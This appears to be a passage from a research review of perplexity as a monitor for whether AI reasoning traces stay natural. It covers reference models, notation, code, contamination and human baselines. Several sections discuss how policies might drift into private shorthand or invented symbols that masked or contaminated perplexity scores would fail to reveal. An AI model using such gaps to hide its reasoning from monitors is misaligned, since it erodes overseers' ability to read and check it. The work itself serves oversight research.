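Al Ali and colleagues repeated the perplexity comparison with a newer reference model. The TOEFL essays still scored lower than the American ones, at 12.2 against 19.9. But in Czech, essays by non-native speakers scored higher than essays by native schoolchildren, at 32.5 against 24.3. They argue that a small vocabulary lowers surprisal while spelling and grammar mistakes raise it, and that mistakes have more effect in Czech because its words have so many forms. The detector Plagramme flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, but its errors hardly correlated with surprisal.

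Kendro and colleagues found no difference in lexical diversity between native and non-native writers of English, which further complicates the vocabulary explanation. The two groups in the original study also differed in more than their first language. The American writers were eighth-graders, and if they made more spelling mistakes than people preparing for a language exam, that alone would have raised the perplexity of their writing. Liang and colleagues' editing experiments still show that plain vocabulary lowers the score, but non-native writing does not reliably score low.

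Simple, repetitive wording can lower a reasoning trace's perplexity without making the trace less human. Grammatical mistakes can raise perplexity, so a policy that starts making them can appear to move from the machine range toward the human one.

### Famous documents

Text that a model has memorised also scores low, whoever wrote it. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it classified three as machine-written. The United States Constitution had the lowest ratio, 0.76. Dividing by the second model's predictions doesn't remove the problem, because even when both models give most of their probability to the correct next word, the small probability they give other words keeps the denominator larger than the numerator.

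Hans and colleagues argue that flagging the Constitution is consistent with what a machine-text detector measures, since a language model could easily produce that text. That defence is reasonable for a detector, but a naturalness measure should count the Constitution as human writing. Similarly, a trace that recites a well-known proof would score low because of the reference model's training data, whether or not the wording suited the problem.

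### Where lower perplexity means less natural

If human text scores higher than machine text, a policy can lower its perplexity by moving away from human writing. In the Czech press comparison, a policy that lowered its perplexity from 27.1 to 8.5 would move from the human average to GPT-4o's. Above the human average, lower perplexity is usually better. For example, Dubois and colleagues' texts at a temperature of 1.1 averaged a perplexity of 612, and many were nonsense.

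Of the temperature settings, 0.5 gave the lowest perplexity, but 0.9 came closest to the human average of 14.3. Ranking the settings by closeness to that average fits better with the vocabulary measures. But texts can come close to the human average and still have a less varied vocabulary than human ones, as happened with locally typical sampling at a threshold of 0.3, which gave a perplexity of 13.7.

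For mathematical reasoning, the exam answers in Mao and colleagues' study suggest that average human perplexity is again higher, but these are all incorrect answers and cover only 14 problems. Until someone scores correct human solutions and model traces on the same problems, there is no good basis for saying whether a given policy is above or below the human average.

### Binoculars as a repair

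The ratio removes part of what makes perplexity hard to interpret. A trace about an unusual subject has high surprisal throughout, but the denominator rises too. This helps less with traces than with essays, because a scorer normally has the question and can put it before the trace. The ratio is also less sensitive to loops, because the later copies add little to either sum. A loop at the end of a trace would therefore lower the ratio less than it lowers perplexity, although the ratio might not reveal the loop either.

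A higher ratio doesn't always mean more natural text. Hans and colleagues scored random sequences of tokens and got an average of about 1.35, which is higher than human text scores. A trace in private shorthand could score high for the same reason. Like perplexity, the ratio needs a target band based on human text, and the band must be computed with the same pair of models. Dubois and colleagues found that detection was worst on texts where the two models' predictions differed most, so the ratio may be least reliable on traces unlike anything in either model's training.

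Some researchers use this ratio to measure naturalness in other kinds of text. *Beyond Rating* (2026) applies it to machine-written peer reviews and treats a low value as a sign of formulaic language. Nobody appears to have validated it for reasoning traces. The studies of trace legibility by Emmons and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues, and Sullivan and Koller use other methods.

Validating perplexity as a measure of naturalness would require human ratings of how natural traces sound, and human reasoning to compare them with. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) notes that people usually write up a solution after they have solved the problem, often stating conclusions before the steps that support them. The study also collected longer human solutions, of about 3,000 tokens, that deliberately recorded the thinking along the way. Scores for texts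 like these would be a fairer target for reasoning traces than scores for essays or finished proofs.

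## How mathematical notation, code and numerals score

Mathematical traces are full of equations, and some contain code. Token-level measurements show that much of this technical text is very easy to predict, though some of it does score badly. This only partly supports the common objection that perplexity penalises such text for looking unlike ordinary prose.

*JustLogic* (2025) provides some evidence for the objection. It compares the perplexity of several collections of logic puzzles under two models. Two of the machine-generated collections, CLUTRR and ProofWriter, scored higher than the paper's own puzzles, and the paper suggests that "unnatural symbolic-like language" is the likely reason. But it didn't test this by rewording the puzzles, and a score for a whole text can't show which tokens raised it.

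### Token costs in real traces

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* gives token log-probabilities for steps from mathematical traces written by large reasoning models. The small base model Qwen3-4B-Base scored the traces. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| How the step begins | Tokens | Surprisal of first token (nats) | Average of the rest (nats) |
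|---|---|---|---|
| "But again, only some cases are covered" | 8 | 6.69 | 1.51 |
| "Wait, but if θ = 120, angle NBM = 30" | 13 | 6.32 | 1.49 |
| "But again, the problem is asking for a value of x" | 67 | 5.48 | 0.33 |
| "Wait, hold on, in triangle ABC, the law of cosines says" | 58 | 6.68 | 0.30 |

The first and third steps are nearly all prose, while the other two contain a lot of notation. Steps of similar length score almost the same with or without much notation. The cosine step states the formula and averages only 0.30 nats per token after its first word. Several of its tokens score 0.05 nats or less, so the reference model gave them a probability of at least 95%. The least probable token in every step is an ordinary English word, "But" or "Wait".

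Some tokens in the θ step must also have been hard for the reference model to predict. The paper prints values for eight of the step's 13 tokens, and the other five must average about 2.6 nats to produce the published mean. The high values could come from the numbers and the angle's name, but the paper doesn't identify the tokens.

Four chosen examples can't establish a general pattern. Larger studies have measured the entropy of the writing model's prediction at each token, which is related to the surprisal that a reference model gives the token that appears but can differ from it. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that low-entropy tokens are often parts of formulas, fragments of code or word endings, while high-entropy tokens are often connectors such as "however" and "thus", or words such as "suppose" that introduce an assumption. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports the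 same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) complicates this by finding "frac", "sqrt" and "theta" among the high-entropy tokens. The results may be compatible if we consider what these tokens do. In LaTeX, the markup language for typesetting mathematics, "frac" begins a fraction. The writer could have used a root or a plain number instead, but after "frac", an opening bracket almost has to follow. *EARL* (2025) found a similar split in code that describes computer hardware. Over 80% of tokens, mostly rigid syntax, had an entropy below 0.15, while the uncertain ones controlled timing or conditions. The keyword "begin" could fall in either group, depending on its context.

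Researchers also disagree about what an unpredictable token means. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks a real fork in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty. *Pruning the Unsurprising* (2025) treats high surprisal at the start of a step as a sign that the step matters, and shortens traces by cutting steps with predictable openings. The same surprisal would lower a trace's naturalness score.

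### Copied, computed and arbitrary tokens

A token's perplexity depends less on whether it is mathematical than on how the writer arrived at it. Suppose the question is "If 17 boxes hold 391 pens, divided equally, how many pens are in each box?" and the trace reads "The equation is 17k = 391, so k = 23". The table gives invented probabilities for the part after "is", using a reference model that can't do the division.

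| Token | Source | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | copied from the question | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| k | arbitrary choice | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| = | syntax | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 391 | copied from the question | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| , | syntax | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| so | connector | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| k | copied from earlier in the line | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| = | syntax | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 23 | newly computed | 0.02 | 3.91 |

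The total is 9.05 nats and the perplexity 2.73. Two tokens, the first k and the 23, account for nearly four-fifths of the total. Now suppose that a stronger reference gives 23 a probability of 0.9, and that either reference gives the more usual letter x a probability of 0.7. The same line of algebra can then have four different perplexities:

| | Reference can't divide | Reference can divide |
|---|---|---|
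| Trace uses k | 2.73 | 1.79 |
| Trace uses x | 1.99 | 1.30 |

Copied tokens have low surprisal for the same reason that loops do. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) measures how well a model copies by giving it a list of nouns twice and expressing the average surprisal on the second list as a percentage of that on the first. The same ratio would work for numbers in traces. Copying errors also stand out because correct copies have such low surprisal. If 391 were miscopied as 319, the surprisal would jump, which would help a reader notice the error.

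The surprisal of a newly computed result is harder to interpret. A reference model that can't divide may give the wrong answer, 27, about the same probability as the correct one, 23, while a model that can divide would give 27 a low probability. High surprisal on a result can therefore mean that the trace contains a mistake or that the reference model couldn't do the calculation, and neither has anything to do with natural wording.

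Naming a variable k is harmless. As *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a token can have high surprisal even though the scoring model could easily have written it, as often happens with the first word of a sentence. The letter is also surprising only once, so it barely changes the average for a long trace. A policy that kept renaming its variables would add surprisal each time, but readers would have good reason to object to the renaming too.

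### Numbers and digits

Numbers were difficult for early language models with fixed vocabularies because there are too many to list. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, compared several ways of predicting numbers in clinical and scientific texts, including memorising common ones and building them digit by digit. Models that handled numbers separately from words had lower perplexity on the numbers than models that treated both alike, by a factor of around 100 in the clinical texts and 10,000 in the scientific ones. Every model was tested on the same texts, so the scores reflect how the models handled numbers more than whether the numbers were natural.

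Spithourakis and Riedel also measured how far predictions were from the true values, which surprisal ignores. If a reference model gives most of its probability to 391 and the trace has 392, the surprisal depends only on the probability the model gave 392, not on how close the two numbers are. That is reasonable for an exact answer but harsh for a rough estimate.

Current models usually split numbers into short groups of digits. Qwen's tokenizers use single digits, while Llama 3's uses groups of up to three. The example above treated each number as one token. Splitting the numbers into single digits lengthens the line from 9 tokens to 13. The probability of 23 might then split into 0.2 for the 2 and 0.1 for the 3, which multiply to the same 0.02. If the other numbers also keep their overall probabilities, the total surprisal stays at 9.05 nats, but the perplexity drops from 2.73 to 2.01.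 This is one reason not to compare scores directly across tokenizers.

Even with one tokenizer, long numbers can distort the average. At one token per digit, a trace that copies a ten-digit number five times adds 50 tokens, nearly all of them easy to predict. In a newly computed number, surprisal may vary from digit to digit. The product of 4,837 and 962 is 4,653,194. A rough estimate gives the first digit, and multiplying 7 by 2 gives the last, but the middle digits depend on a chain of carries. A reference model that is weak at arithmetic may predict the first and last digits well but assign very low probability to the middle ones.

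### The predictability of code

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) found that code is more predictable than English, even though programmers keep inventing names. The study trained n-gram models on 90% of a collection of text and computed the average surprisal on the remaining 10%. With the longest n-grams, English averaged just under 8 bits per token. Java code was much lower, and some projects fell below 2 bits.

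These low scores came from models trained on very similar code. A model trained on one Java project always predicted unseen parts of that project better than it predicted other projects. Programs for one kind of task, such as graphics or email, averaged 3 to 4.5 bits when the model had trained on the same kind and 5 to 5.5 bits when it had trained on other kinds. Code might be harder to predict than English for a reference model trained on little code, so the study shows only that code doesn't have to score badly.

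Strict grammar explains only part of why code is more predictable than English. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) tried to remove its effect by deleting keywords, operators and punctuation from Java and function words from English. In another test, they gave models the full grammatical structure of both. Java remained more predictable in both tests. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that the gap is usually 3 to 4 bits per token and that removing syntax markers widened it to between 4 and 8 bits.

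That looks inconsistent with *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020), which reports that names carry most of the entropy in code and that syntax makes code look more predictable than it is. Both could be right, because deleting syntax would make code harder to predict, but deleting function words could have a larger effect on English.

Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu think that programmers deliberately stick to familiar forms because code takes so much effort to read and write. They found similar repetitiveness in legal and technical English, recipes and essays by language learners. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since each kind of text has other peculiarities. The finding also suggests that careful technical writing by people may have lower perplexity than general prose. If so, a target band based on essays or news would be too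 high for mathematical traces.

### Surprisal and code comprehension

Code also allows a cleaner test of whether predictable text is easier to understand, because two versions of a line can look different and do the same thing. *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan, 2020) used 64 lines of Java, each paired with an equivalent version made by swapping terms or by adding or removing optional parentheses. In the experiment, 111 programmers worked out the results, each seeing only one version of any line. Correct answers took an average of 21.8 seconds for the more predictable versions and 23.3 seconds for the more surprising ones. Accuracy also tended to be higher for the predictable versions, but that difference could have been due to chance.

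In some pairs, though, people did much better on the version with higher surprisal. For example, 93.1% of people correctly worked out `(2.0 / sampleSize) * (prediction - lb)`. Removing the first pair of parentheses lowered the surprisal, but only 57.1% got the new version right. Adding optional parentheses to a loop raised its surprisal, but people solved it 26.1 seconds faster. These examples suggest that perplexity can penalise redundant marks that help readers. A policy that dropped such marks from its algebra could score better but be harder to follow.

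Eye-tracking has produced less support for surprisal. *Investigating the Relationship Between Surprisal and Processing in Programming Languages* (Dodd, Reese and Morgan, 2024) analysed recordings of 147 programmers reading short programs. Surprisal had no significant effect on how long people looked at a token. People were also less likely to look back from a surprising token, the opposite of what usually happens in prose. Dodd and colleagues caution that the programs were simple, with little variation in surprisal, and that the recordings may not have been precise enough to show which token a person was looking at.

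*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result. The study used recordings of 24 people's brain activity as they read clean and confusing versions of 72 code snippets. The confusing versions contained expressions such as `3 + V1++`, which uses a variable's value and then increases it. The researchers compared the highest token perplexity in each expression with a brain response that also appears when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way. The correlation was 0.47 for the confusing expressions and 0.05 for their clean counterparts.

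They then searched for perplexity peaks without using the labels. After they filtered out several categories, including names and punctuation, the search found 64% of the known confusing expressions. But it also flagged 112 regions in the clean snippets, almost as many as the 115 in the confusing ones. Some of the flagged clean regions may have been hard to read, since their perplexity had a correlation of 0.31 with the brain response.

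The relationship between perplexity and difficulty mostly disappears for longer pieces of code. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with how often people correctly answered questions about 50 Java methods. The correlation with difficulty was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The paper also compared 171 pairs of methods from before and after a reviewer-suggested change meant to make the code easier to understand. The earlier version had the higher perplexity in 47% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

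One problem is that a few tokens dominate the score, often rare names, unusual constants or separators. Rong and colleagues tried capping each method's token perplexities at its 80th percentile. This greatly reduced the effect of extreme values, but the cap applies to confusing expressions and rare names alike. The human measure was also noisy. For half of the methods, 40% to 60% of answers were correct, so people didn't agree on whether the code was hard.

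Together, the experiments support using surprisal to find short passages worth checking, but offer little support for averaging it over a whole trace to judge how hard the trace's code is to follow. The same may well be true of algebra.

### Compressed notes

The objection that perplexity penalises legitimate text is strongest for scratch work. A mathematician who has already established that A is 1 can validly write "AC=26, so C=26" as shorthand for "Since A = 1 and AC = 26, it follows that C = 26". Suppose the note has 8 tokens with a total surprisal of 10 nats, and the full sentence has 15 tokens with a total of 12. The note has less total surprisal, but its perplexity is 3.49, compared with 2.23 for the sentence, because it leaves out easily predicted words that would lower the average surprisal per token.

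People write like this for themselves, so the note may be natural by the definition used here. A reference model was probably trained on many more finished solutions than scratch notes, because few people publish their notes. It may therefore give high perplexity to a normal way of writing.

The reference model can also assign a high probability to the note's last token, the second 26, by copying the first 26 without using the fact that A is 1. If A were 2, the conclusion would be false, but the token's probability might be hardly any lower.

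*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) has a procedure that could help measure the effect of compression. To make AI agents cheaper to run, it uses prompts designed to shorten their reasoning in several styles, from relaxed prose to fragments and symbols, while keeping every fact that affects the next decision. Scoring all the versions of one trace would show how much perplexity changes when the style becomes more compressed and the content stays the same. A high score could still come from either ordinary abbreviations or a private code that only the policy uses, and someone would have to try reading the text to tell which.

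### Masking, separate scores and human solutions

The simplest fix is to mask the formulas, leaving their tokens out of the average but keeping them in the reference model's context, because the surrounding words often depend on them. Nobody appears to have tested this on mathematical traces. The closest method is in *TRACER* (2026), which looks for signs of trouble in conversations between AI agents and users. It averages surprisal over "content-bearing" tokens, which it selects with a list of common words, a check for pure numbers and a threshold that removes very predictable tokens. That threshold would be a poor choice for measuring naturalness, because it would exclude most of the tokens in a repetitive loop.

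Masking can raise the score as well as lower it. Suppose a 1,000-token trace has 600 tokens of prose at 1.2 nats each and 400 tokens of notation at 0.3. Its perplexity is 2.32, and masking the notation raises it to 3.32. If training then increases notation to 60% of the trace, the unmasked perplexity falls to 1.93, although neither the prose nor the notation has become more predictable. The masked score correctly stays at 3.32, since it covers only the prose.

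Masking notation hides any drift in it. A policy could start giving standard symbols new meanings or replace whole phrases with invented symbols, and the masked score might barely move. It is also hard to decide what to mask. "So x must be 3" is partly prose and partly an equation, and if a policy stopped using LaTeX, an automatic mask that looks for LaTeX would find nothing to remove.

Scoring prose and notation separately keeps more information than a single overall score. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction within code. Developers read both a formal channel, which the computer executes, and a natural-language channel of names and comments, which helps people understand the program. For a trace, a researcher could report separate averages for words, notation and numbers, along with each group's share of the tokens. The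 shares matter because a change in the mixture can move the overall score, as in the example above.

Even with separate scores, a researcher can't tell whether the reference model gave 23 a low probability because the trace is odd or because the division is hard. Comparing the trace with human solutions to the same problem helps. If a person and a policy both divide 391 by 17, both solutions contain 23, and much of its contribution to the score cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Less of it cancels if they use different methods or if one of them skips steps.

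Rough working again matches a trace better than a polished proof does, though it may be much less predictable than the policy's text, as the students' mistaken steps were in the exam answers that Mao and colleagues scored. Researchers would also need many problems, because a short solution may contain only a dozen words of prose, too few for a stable score.

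## How the choice of reference model changes the score

A target band built from human solutions applies only to the reference model that scored them. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) scored one published set of test prompts with 11 open models from three families, and the perplexities ranged from 26 to 169. Differences in architecture and token counts probably explain part of that spread. The score also depends on each model's training text, which determines what a low score means.

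### What each kind of reference measures

With the policy's own base model as the reference, the score reflects how far training has moved the policy, whether or not the change is an improvement. *SAGE* (2026) used this reference on two competition geometry problems, with 64 responses from a Qwen mathematics model and 64 from each of four versions trained by reinforcement learning. The versions trained with the paper's own methods produced more responses with very high perplexity than those trained with standard methods. *SAGE* counts this as a success because its methods are meant to preserve rare lines of reasoning, but someone looking for language drift could have taken the same result as a warning.

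Perplexity under the model from before reinforcement learning may reveal little about what the training changed. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid et al., 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Given the same preceding text, their predictions differed most at the first two tokens of a response and only slightly after that. A change confined to the opening would barely affect the perplexity of a trace several thousand tokens long.

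Perplexity under an unrelated base model measures how closely the trace resembles a broad mixture of web pages, books and code. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for 150 mathematical traces. The originals had a mean perplexity of 2.33. The paper's rewrites, in a more formal register, scored 3.79, although an AI judge rated them nearly as good overall (3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01). A competing method whose output had collapsed into repeated phrases had the lowest perplexity, 1.42, but the judge gave that output only 2.03 for naturalness. Repetitive text can therefore score as natural under an unrelated reference model, as it can under any other.

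If the reference is an instruction-tuned or reasoning model, the score reflects how likely that assistant would have been to write the trace. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which uses surprisal to measure variety among responses, argues for base models instead, because a tuned model may give different probabilities to text that follows its alignment training and text that violates it. A trace in which a model considers breaking a rule could then score as unnatural even if its wording is ordinary.

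Human judgments give some support for preferring base models. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with people's ratings of how novel metaphors were. Instruction tuning weakened the correlation in most cases, except for Llama models on one group of datasets. But the tuned models received no prompt, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed to the weaker correlation. Sullivan and Koller accept the risk of a poorer match with human judgments when they use three instruction-tuned models to approximate human language.

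Small models need little compute, and they fit human reading times better than large ones do. An n-gram model needs even less compute, and its fixed counts give it an advantage over neural models. It can't adapt to earlier parts of the trace, so the tenth copy of a phrase has the same surprisal as the second, and a loop of ordinary prose would keep a roughly ordinary score. But when a trace copies the number 391 from the question, the model also can't use the question to predict it, so legitimate copying raises the score.

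The last option is a model trained only on text from before machine writing spread. GPT-2 qualifies, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean. Some series are built with a different training cutoff for each model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a similar series with versions from 1999 to 2024. Scoring the same traces with successive versions would show whether the traces become more predictable with later cutoffs, although the versions may also differ in other ways.

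Some reference models have training cutoffs too early to be useful here. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from before 1913. Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes as one of the largest historical models, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930. Neither should have seen LaTeX or Python, so both would give low probability to normal modern reasoning traces that use them.

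Even a clean reference can score machine text lower than human text, as GPT-2 did with the 2026 rewrites in *Voice Under Revision*.

### Lessons from filtering web pages

Engineers used reference models to rank other people's writing before anyone scored reasoning traces. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) looked for good training text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each of 48 languages, they trained a 5-gram model on Wikipedia, scored the pages with it and split them by perplexity into three equal groups, called head, middle and tail.

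The ranking was useful, since word representations learned from the English head scored 77.9 on an analogy test, compared with 62.0 for those learned from the tail. But the tail also contained valid writing with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, so Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete anything because of its score.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied which writers such filters favour. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves, then applied ten filters, including one based on perplexity under a Wikipedia model. Keeping the 10% of pages with the best perplexity scores would retain 24% of pages from legal sites and 20% from sites about research and universities. Removing the worst-scoring 10% would delete 24% of pages from women's fashion sites. Pages by people in less prestigious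 occupations also scored slightly worse. Some of the poor scores seem reasonable, since many pages in the heavily filtered topics were lists of product names and specifications.

The same study shows that two filters can use the same reference text and still give quite different scores. Across topics, the perplexity scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of a classifier that also used Wikipedia as its model of good writing, but 0.86 with those of a tool that only identifies English.

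Other studies looked at quality filters more broadly. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than mainstream English, but two of the other three used Wikipedia as a standard. Most of the 16 were also classifiers, so the result doesn't show that Wikipedia perplexity has this bias. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the classifier behind GPT-3's training data. According to Lucy and colleagues' summary, it found that the classifier preferred school newspapers from wealthier, better educated and urban areas.

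These preferences can carry over into trace scoring, because many base models were trained on filtered web text. In one training corpus that Deas and colleagues examined, only 0.007% of documents contained African American Language. A model trained on that corpus would have had little chance to learn it and might well assign it high surprisal. Mathematicians' rough notes could also get high surprisal, since they resemble specialist forum posts more than encyclopedia articles.

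### References trained on machine reasoning

Recent base models have a different problem because their training data includes reasoning traces written by other models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining stage, a late part of base-model training, in which at least 8.3 billion of 100 billion tokens came from synthetic "thinking" data, including traces from the QwQ and Gemini models. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 850 billion tokens of reasoning data at the same stage, about half of it synthesised. At the extreme, *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text.

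Ordinary web pages add to the contamination. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that nearly a quarter of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central.

A small share of machine traces can be enough to make them predictable. Let m be the distribution of the machine traces in the training data and ε their share of the documents. If the reference model p learned the training mixture perfectly, it would give any trace z a probability of at least ε times m(z), so

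$$-\log p(z)\le -\log m(z)+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The last term is added only once per trace. If ε is 8.3%, the term is 2.5 nats, which over 1,000 tokens raises perplexity by only 0.25% compared with scoring the trace under m itself. Even if only one document in a thousand is a machine trace, the term is 6.9 nats. In effect, the model can infer the kind of document from the first few tokens and then predict the rest in the same style. Real models learn the mixture imperfectly, and a policy may drift beyond anything in the reference's training data, so the actual increase in perplexity will be larger.

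Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed how strongly midtraining data affects which words a model predicts. In Olmo-3-7B's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces open with "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data, then retrained the model from the same checkpoint. The probability of "Okay" at the start of a response fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, raising its surprisal from 1.9 to 14.5 nats. When a response began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data favoured continuations such as "Little", while the model trained on the edited data predicted a comma, then "Let" or "so", as if starting to solve a problem.

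Adding more clean text to a reference model's training data may not do much to offset contamination. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) compares models trained from scratch with and without books that contained certain test sentences. The contaminated models assigned the leaked sentences higher probability, and the gap stayed about the same as the amount of other training data grew. This finding is about exact sentences, though, and a style might behave differently.

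None of these studies measured how much contamination lowers the perplexity of drifted traces. The cleanest test would use two reference models that differ only in whether their training data included machine reasoning. *It's All Training* trained such a pair, with 600 million parameters each, to compare their accuracy. Both learned from synthetic text, so comparing them would show the effect of machine reasoning but not of machine writing in general.

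### Why a model's own traces can score worse

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-scoring comparison of seven models in which most gave their own traces higher average perplexity than other models' traces. This is surprising because one would expect a model to predict its own traces better than those of other models.

Entropy can explain this. When model A scores its own traces, there is no divergence and the average surprisal is A's entropy, H(A). When it scores B's traces, the average is H(B) + KL(B ‖ A). B's traces will therefore score lower if B's entropy is below A's by more than the divergence. Here is an invented example in nats per token, where KL(A ‖ B) is 0.25 and KL(B ‖ A) is 0.20:

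| | Traces by A (entropy 0.60) | Traces by B (entropy 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Scored by B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Model A gives model B's traces a lower score than its own, although A still predicts its own traces better than B does. With unmodified sampling and equal token counts, the model that wrote a set of traces always gives that set a lower average surprisal than any other model does. But this doesn't determine how one model will score two different sets.

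Entropy could explain the reversal in most models in a group, but a reversal in all of them would have needed another cause. The entropies cancel when averaged over all pairs, leaving only the divergences, which can't be negative, so at least one model must give its own traces a score no higher than its average for the others.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) found the same connection between variety and surprisal in a simpler setting, one-word answers from 105 models. It measured how surprising each model's answers were compared with the rest of the group's. Models that varied their answers more also had higher surprisal, with a correlation of 0.85. For trace scoring, then, a reference from the policy's own family doesn't guarantee a low score.

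### The question, the template and the arithmetic

Putting the question before the trace in the reference model's input lowers the surprisal of anything the trace takes from the question. Suppose the names and quantities a trace restates add 80 nats of surprisal without the question and 5 nats with it. Leaving the question out multiplies the perplexity of a 150-token trace by 1.65 and that of a 1,000-token trace by 1.08, because perplexity averages surprisal over tokens. Scores computed without the question can therefore improve during training just because the traces get longer.

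An instruction-tuned reference normally receives text inside a chat template, which uses markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that models write less varied text with a full template than with simple prompts. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models were asked for a metaphor about time. With the template they mostly wrote about rivers and weavers, but without it they also wrote about mirrors, architects and shadows. Both papers studied generated text, not the scoring of existing text. Still, if a template concentrates the reference's probability on fewer responses, it leaves less for the others, so an unusual trace will probably have higher perplexity with the template than without it.

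Reasoning models have a marker that opens the thinking part of a reply. *It's All Training* inserts this marker by hand when testing its models, to match their training. Without the marker, the trace appears where a finished answer normally goes, and the model may assign a much lower probability to an opening such as "Okay, so". Base models are sensitive to formatting too. In *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024), adding a start token weakened the linear relationship between the perplexities from the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families.

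Numerical precision should matter less, provided the software keeps its sums in 32-bit arithmetic. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so rounding a model's raw output scores can shift a token's surprisal slightly. These errors partly cancel over a long trace. Adding up the surprisals in bfloat16 would cause much larger errors, because values above 1,024 are 8 apart and adding 2.5 to the total leaves it unchanged. For a 1,000-token trace at 2.5 nats per token, the total would stop at 1,024, giving a perplexity of 2.8 instead of 12.2. Compressing the model's weights to 4 or 8 bits changes the model itself, so it creates a slightly different reference.

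### Using several references and a human baseline

The usual precaution is to score the traces with several unrelated reference models and check whether the models rank the traces in the same order. Rankings tend to agree better than raw scores. *Superfiltering* (2024) found that small models and the larger LLaMA2-7B ranked examples from three instruction datasets similarly by perplexity. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranked programming languages by their perplexity under 18 models. Shell scripts came last under every model, but languages with similar scores could swap places.

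Agreement between reference models is less reassuring when the models are similar. In the medical study, scores from nearly all models were positively correlated, but they clustered by family, with the GPT-2 models in one cluster and the LLaMA models in another. Three Llama models therefore provide much less evidence than three models with different training data. Even models from different companies may have trained on the same web pages and machine-generated traces, and neural reference models generally give repetitive loops low perplexity. A better set would include one model from before 2022 and perhaps an n-gram model, which would make different mistakes.

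Contamination could reverse a ranking. The perplexities below are invented examples for an older reference model and a newer one trained on many machine traces. Each ratio compares a trace's perplexity with the average for human solutions to the same problems under the same reference model.

| Text | Older reference | Ratio to human | Newer reference | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions (average) | 9 | 1.00 | 7 | 1.00 |
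| Trace 1: textbook prose | 8 | 0.89 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Trace 2: typical machine reasoning | 11 | 1.22 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Trace 3: clipped machine notes | 15 | 1.67 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

By raw perplexity, trace 1 is the most predictable under the older reference and the least predictable under the newer one. Comparing the traces with the human average removes the contradiction in this case. Trace 1 is closest to that average under both references, and trace 3 is furthest from it, above it under the older reference and below it under the newer one. This comparison won't always work. If trace 3 had a perplexity of 7 under the newer reference, it would have matched the human average there, and its difference from human text would have been visible only under the older reference.

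Ratios to a baseline also vary a lot with the reference model. In the comparison of 11 models, the test prompts were less predictable than a baseline text under every model, but the ratio was 1.18 under one Qwen model and 6.31 under a Gemma model. The direction of a difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

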